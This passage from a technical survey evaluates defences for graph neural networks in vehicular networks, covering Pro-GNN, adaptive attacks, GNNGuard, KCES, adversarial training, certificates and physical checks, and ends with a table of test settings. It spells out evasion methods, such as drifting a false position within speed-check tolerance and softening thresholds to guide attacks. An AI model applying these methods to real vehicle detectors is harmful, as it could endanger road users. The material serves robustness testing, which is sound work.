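Pro-GNN, from *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), rebuilds the whole graph. It replaces the adjacency matrix A with a matrix S of link weights and learns S together with the model, by lowering

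Loss + β₁ · ‖S − A‖_F² + (β₂/2) · Σ_ij S_ij · ‖ X_i/√d_i − X_j/√d_j ‖²

The middle term keeps S close to the observed graph, and the last term penalises links between nodes with different features. After each such step, the algorithm shrinks the singular values of S and then its entries, which favours a simple graph with few links. For the toy graph with the false link a–c, the squared differences in the last term are 4.5 for a–c, 2.3 for R–c, 0.8 for R–b and 0.35 for R–a. The false link therefore gets the largest penalty, but the true link R–c gets the second largest.

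Pro-GNN is slow because every update of S needs a singular value decomposition of a matrix with a row for each node. It also learns S for one particular graph, which in a vehicular network would be out of date before training finished.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Until about 2022, researchers usually tested a defence with perturbations computed on an undefended model. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, mainly the most cited in their category. They designed attacks against each one, and also retuned the defences to make them harder to break. The attacker knew the model, its parameters, the data and the defence.

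Each defence's score measured how far its accuracy stayed above that of a model that ignores links, over a range of attack budgets. The adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40% on average compared with the usual tests, and almost half of the defences did worse than a plain graph convolutional network. One of these, SVD-GCN, keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links. Two other defences kept some of their advantage in some settings. One is GRAND, which deletes features at random during training, and the other is a network that replaces the average over neighbours with a soft version of the median.

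One defence filters out links between documents that have few words in common. A first working attack on it took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to avoid links the filter would remove. Breaking SVD-GCN took three days. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, probably because a filter can only remove links, not restore missing ones.

GNNGuard is also vulnerable because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. Suppose that every node in the toy graph has a second feature whose learned weight in the detector is zero, and that this feature is 1 for both a and R. An attacker links a fake vehicle with features (−4, 6) to a. Its cosine similarity with a is 0.196, so GNNGuard keeps the link. GNNGuard then assigns weights of 0.333 to a itself, 0.540 to R and 0.127 to the fake vehicle. The resulting score for a is −0.067, so the detector flags an honest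 vehicle. Limiting the range of each feature could prevent this, but GNNGuard does not do so.

A hard cut-off can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because the gradient is zero for every link below the cut-off. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed or softened such steps while searching for a perturbation, then restored the full defence to measure the damage. The same method should help with the distance thresholds of vehicular graphs. If the attacker temporarily replaces the 300 m cut-off with the link weight 1/(1 + exp((d − 300)/20)), where d is the distance in metres, a small shift in position changes every weight slightly, so the gradient can guide the search.

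These results come from two citation networks with fewer than 2,500 papers each, and the attacks changed only links. Only one of the seven defences included protection for features, and in preliminary tests it gave little benefit even against non-adaptive feature attacks. This is a serious gap for road sensors, where an attacker can change only features.

### Two newer filters

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, score each link by its effect on a measure of how hard the graph is to learn:

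C = 2 · yᵀ H⁻¹ y / N

N is the number of nodes, H records how similar the nodes are after message passing, and y contains provisional labels from a clustering algorithm. A link's score is the absolute change in C from removing that link. KCES deletes the highest-scoring links before the model trains. When Metattack altered 25% of the links in Cora, KCES raised accuracy from 53.1% to 83.0%, close to the 84.0% on clean data.

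The attacks in this comparison altered the graph before KCES cleaned it, so the attacker did not try to avoid high scores. An adaptive attacker could add the score to its objective as a penalty, or try to raise the scores of true links so that KCES deletes those links.

The theory behind the deletions is also less convincing than the accuracy figures. Because the score is an absolute value, a link gets a high score whether removing it makes the graph easier or harder to learn. The paper's bound on the error after removing a link rises with the score, which by itself is no reason to remove that link. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues deleted 75% of PubMed's links. A model that still does well without them probably relies mostly on features, and a radio controller that needs data on who interferes with whom could not tolerate the same loss.

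*Graph Agent Network* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model, called an agent, at every node. Each agent exchanges data and learned functions with its direct neighbours. It learns to classify its own node, to estimate a node's number of links from its features, and to judge whether two nodes are likely neighbours. To find false links, the system picks nodes that give little weight to one of their neighbours. An unrelated agent then estimates the link count of each of these nodes and, if the estimate is wrong, checks the node's links one by one.

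Liu and colleagues argue that each agent's limited view stops malicious messages from spreading, and so protects against a "secondary attack", which uses the defence itself as the surrogate model. They cite an experiment in which such an attack misled 72.8% of nodes under an earlier defence. For their own system, they mainly claim the best accuracy on graphs that an attacker has already altered. Accuracy on those graphs does not measure how well the agents would cope with links chosen to pass their checks.

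The design would suit vehicular networks poorly. Each agent stores one attention weight per neighbour and learns over many rounds of exchange, but vehicles constantly gain and lose neighbours. A vehicle's speed and heading are also weak predictors of how many others are in range. And vehicles would have to accept learned functions from their neighbours, so a malicious vehicle could falsify those too.

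### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training searches for model parameters θ that do well on the worst permitted graph:

minimise over θ: max over (X′, A′) in Φ of Σ_u Loss( f_θ(X′, A′)_u, y_u )

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the combined problem exactly for a realistic network, so each training step attacks the current model and then updates it on the perturbed graph. If the attack takes 20 gradient steps, training takes roughly 20 times longer, but the trained model runs at normal speed. The protection depends on which perturbations the training attack covers, as the results for SepAT, the traffic forecasters and the intrusion detectors showed.

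Xu, Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training also helped against link attacks. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, traced most of that gain to the use of predicted labels in training. The earlier procedure trained a model on the labelled nodes, used it to predict labels for all the others, and then trained a new model on everything. Because the test nodes were in the same graph, the new model had already been trained on them in their clean state. Without the predicted labels, adversarial training sometimes made the model less robust.

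They also prove that a model can be perfectly robust in such a test without learning anything useful, by storing the clean training graph and using it in place of whatever graph arrives later. This fails for moving vehicles, whose graph changes from moment to moment. It is legitimate for the links of a sensor graph, because the operator has a road map and can store the true links and ignore any others.

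Gosch and colleagues then repeated the experiments with test nodes that the model had not seen, and used a more flexible kind of message passing:

output = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … )

H contains each node's own processed features, and training chooses the coefficients γ, so a model trained under attack can learn to rely less on neighbours. In the toy graph, with equal weights of 0.5 on the first two terms, vehicle a's score is 0.786 without the false link and 0.362 with it, and the detector classifies the vehicle correctly in both cases. On Cora-ML, adversarial training with this design reduced the accuracy lost under attack to about a quarter of that lost with standard training. However, the model then makes less use of neighbours' measurements, which it needs to detect vehicle m's constant position offset.

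The same paper criticises the budgets used in earlier work. A budget of five per cent of the links in its version of Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links, so an attacker could replace entire neighbourhoods. Gosch and colleagues add a limit per node. This is sensible for citation networks, but on a road a limit of half a node's links would exclude vehicle m's single false position.

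Researchers continue to study adversarial training, for example in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024). Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Security*, found that training on graphs with varied structure also makes a model more robust than training on highly regular ones. A vehicular model should therefore probably train on quiet roads, queues and junctions. The same study found that perturbations computed on small models transfer better to other models, so testing can start with a small model, which takes little compute.

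### Guaranteed bounds

Attacks can only put an upper bound on a model's robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that a lower bound typically comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a particular output.

Randomised smoothing obtains a robustness guarantee by running the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and taking the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning answer appears with probability p, that answer provably remains the most common under any change to the input with an overall size below σ · z(p), where z(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

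This works for any model, including one with hard thresholds. A defender could make many copies of the reported positions, add random noise to each, and rebuild the links for every copy. With noise of 50 m and an answer that wins 90% of the votes, the guarantee covers a false displacement of up to 50 · 1.28 = 64 m. To cover vehicle m's false displacement of 292 m with the same noise, all but about three in a billion copies would have to agree. With noise of 200 m, 93% agreement would be enough, but shifts that large would rewire much of a graph with a 300 m threshold, and the votes might be useless.

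Convex relaxation needs no random copies. It follows the range of possible values through the network and replaces each ReLU with simpler bounds. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These conditions are linear, so an optimiser can find the lowest score that satisfies all of them. The true lowest score cannot be below that.

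A cruder version tracks only the lowest and highest value at each node and is easy to calculate by hand. If every feature in the toy graph can change by up to 0.5, and the network has two layers with a ReLU between them, a's value after the first layer is at least 0.571 − 0.854 · 0.5 = 0.144. R's value may be negative, in which case the ReLU sets it to 0. Vehicle a's final score is therefore at least 0.5 · 0.144 = 0.072, so no such perturbation can get it flagged. The ranges widen with each layer, so in deeper networks the bound is often too loose to be useful. Link changes are even harder to bound because they alter the weights in Â as well as the values.

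Neither kind of certificate shows that the original answer was right. They also do not cover what happened in training, and the adaptive backdoor attack described earlier usually got past randomised smoothing. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* describes a related method for trained models, RobustCRF, which adjusts a prediction on the assumption that similar graphs should get similar predictions.

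### Physical checks

Checking reports against plausible speeds, radio range and road maps takes very little computation and needs no access to the model. These checks limit the attacker directly, since a report that fails never enters the graph. They could also make robustness certificates more useful, because the certificates would need to cover only the reports that pass.

An attacker who knows the tolerance of the speed check can stay within it. With a tolerance of 2.5 m/s and one message per second, a vehicle can move its claimed position another 2.5 m ahead of its true position with each message, reaching an error of 292 m after 117 seconds. With a tolerance of 25 m/s, reaching the same error takes 12 seconds. If the vehicle also reports a false speed that matches its claimed positions, this check does not limit how fast the error grows.

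Checks against other vehicles' measurements, such as the signal-strength and consensus checks described earlier, are much harder for an attacker to pass, provided that enough honest vehicles can observe what is being checked.

### The vehicle that reports a real hazard

Message-passing defences tend to rely on neighbours resembling each other. Usually they do, but the first car to reach a patch of ice or a crash round a bend should send data unlike any other car's.

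GNNGuard cuts the true link between R and c in the toy graph because their features have opposite signs. This raises R's value from 0.05 to 0.733, the value it would have if c were absent. The cut does no harm if c's report of −2 is false, but if the report correctly describes a dangerous road surface, R's value no longer reflects the danger. A median has a similar effect. The median of R's own value and its neighbours' values is 0.6, and it would stay at 0.6 however far c's report fell below −2.

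Average accuracy barely falls when a defence discards genuine reports of rare events. If one message in 1,000 describes a real hazard, a filter that discards all such messages loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test set therefore needs enough genuine rare events to measure separately how many the defence suppresses.

A better design might exclude an unusual report from the average but still pass it on as unconfirmed, so that the receiver can slow down or wait for confirmation from another source. Waiting can be dangerous because a car may travel 30 m every second, and an attacker can use fake identities to confirm a false report. A roadside camera, or a vehicle whose position others have verified, provides stronger confirmation than a count of matching messages.

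In radio allocation, the assumption fails more directly because linked pairs often need different settings. Suppose the two pairs from the radio section really do interfere with each other at a gain of 1. If a filter removes the link between them, the controller turns both transmitters on and they deliver 1.93 bits in total, compared with 4.39 if only one were on. Zhang and Zitnik offer a variant for graphs that join unlike nodes, which compares the nodes' positions in the link pattern instead of their features. But two pairs with similar positions may interfere strongly or hardly at all, so the controller could not use this comparison to decide which channel reports to believe.

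### Response time and moving links

A defence for safety messages has to keep up with ten broadcasts a second from every vehicle. The physical checks and GNNGuard's weights are probably fast enough, but smoothing is much harder to run in time. Shen and colleagues' radio model takes 6 milliseconds for 1,000 pairs, so running it on 1,000 noisy copies one after another would take 6 seconds. A traffic forecaster that updates every five minutes has ample time for the same calculation.

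KCES recomputes H and its inverse for every link. With 200 vehicles, one inversion takes on the order of 200³ = 8 million operations, so each update of a graph with 1,000 links takes about 8 billion. With 100,000 vehicles, one inversion would take about 10¹⁵ operations.

The history of a link could help a defender, because a fake vehicle often has none. However, two cars that pass in opposite directions, each travelling at 30 m/s with a radio range of 300 m, are in contact for only 10 seconds. Ignoring new neighbours for one second would lose a tenth of that contact, when an early warning is most useful. Real vehicles also appear suddenly from side streets and tunnels.

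### Settings for a test

A vehicular test can borrow most of its procedure from Mujkanovic and colleagues:

1. Apply perturbations computed on other models. If these already work, the defence has failed and no further attack is necessary.
2. Try a search without gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that testing every single link change was usually the strongest attack on one target. For one vehicle's position the equivalent is cheap, as a square 500 m wide contains only 2,601 points at 10 m spacing.
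3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model, softening any hard thresholds during the search.
4. Restore every threshold, filter and plausibility check, rebuild the links from the reports, and record the worst result from all the attacks.

The table gives one setting for each vehicular task. The budgets are starting points, and a tester should raise them until the defence fails. In every row, the attacker acts while the trained model runs. An operator who retrains on collected data should repeat the test with the same changes made to the training set.

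| Task | Attacker's position | What changes | When | Knowledge | Budget | Physical limits | Loss to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecasting | Compromised road sensors | Speed readings; links stay as on the road map | Last 12 readings before a forecast | Model and defence; no future speeds | 1 sensor, then 5 neighbouring ones | Speeds and rates of change found in recorded traffic, including crashes | Error in travel time on the attacked road; extra minutes for rerouted drivers |
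| Radio allocation | One vehicle that reports its own channels | Channel and interference values | Each allocation round | Model and defence; channel values one round old | 1 vehicle, then 3 | Signal strengths that fit the reported distances | Data rate and late safety messages on the true channels |
| Misbehaviour detection | Vehicle with valid credentials and spare identities | Position, speed and heading; links follow from position | Every message for 60 seconds | Model, defence and check tolerances | 1 vehicle, then 2 fakes as well | Speed, range and map checks; signal strength possible from one antenna | Dishonest vehicles missed; honest vehicles excluded; real hazards suppressed |
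| Intrusion detection inside the vehicle | Compromised control unit | Values sent under another unit's identifier | Continuously during a drive | Model and alarm threshold | 1 identifier at its normal message rate | Values and rates of change possible for the real component | Time until the alarm; false alarms per hour of driving |
| Shared perception | One sender in a group of 4 | Its feature map | Every frame, within 100 milliseconds | Receiver's model and defence; earlier frames | 1 sender, with changes from 10% of its clean message's size upwards | Message format; object movement that is possible from frame to frame | Missed objects that only senders can see; collisions and needless braking in simulation |
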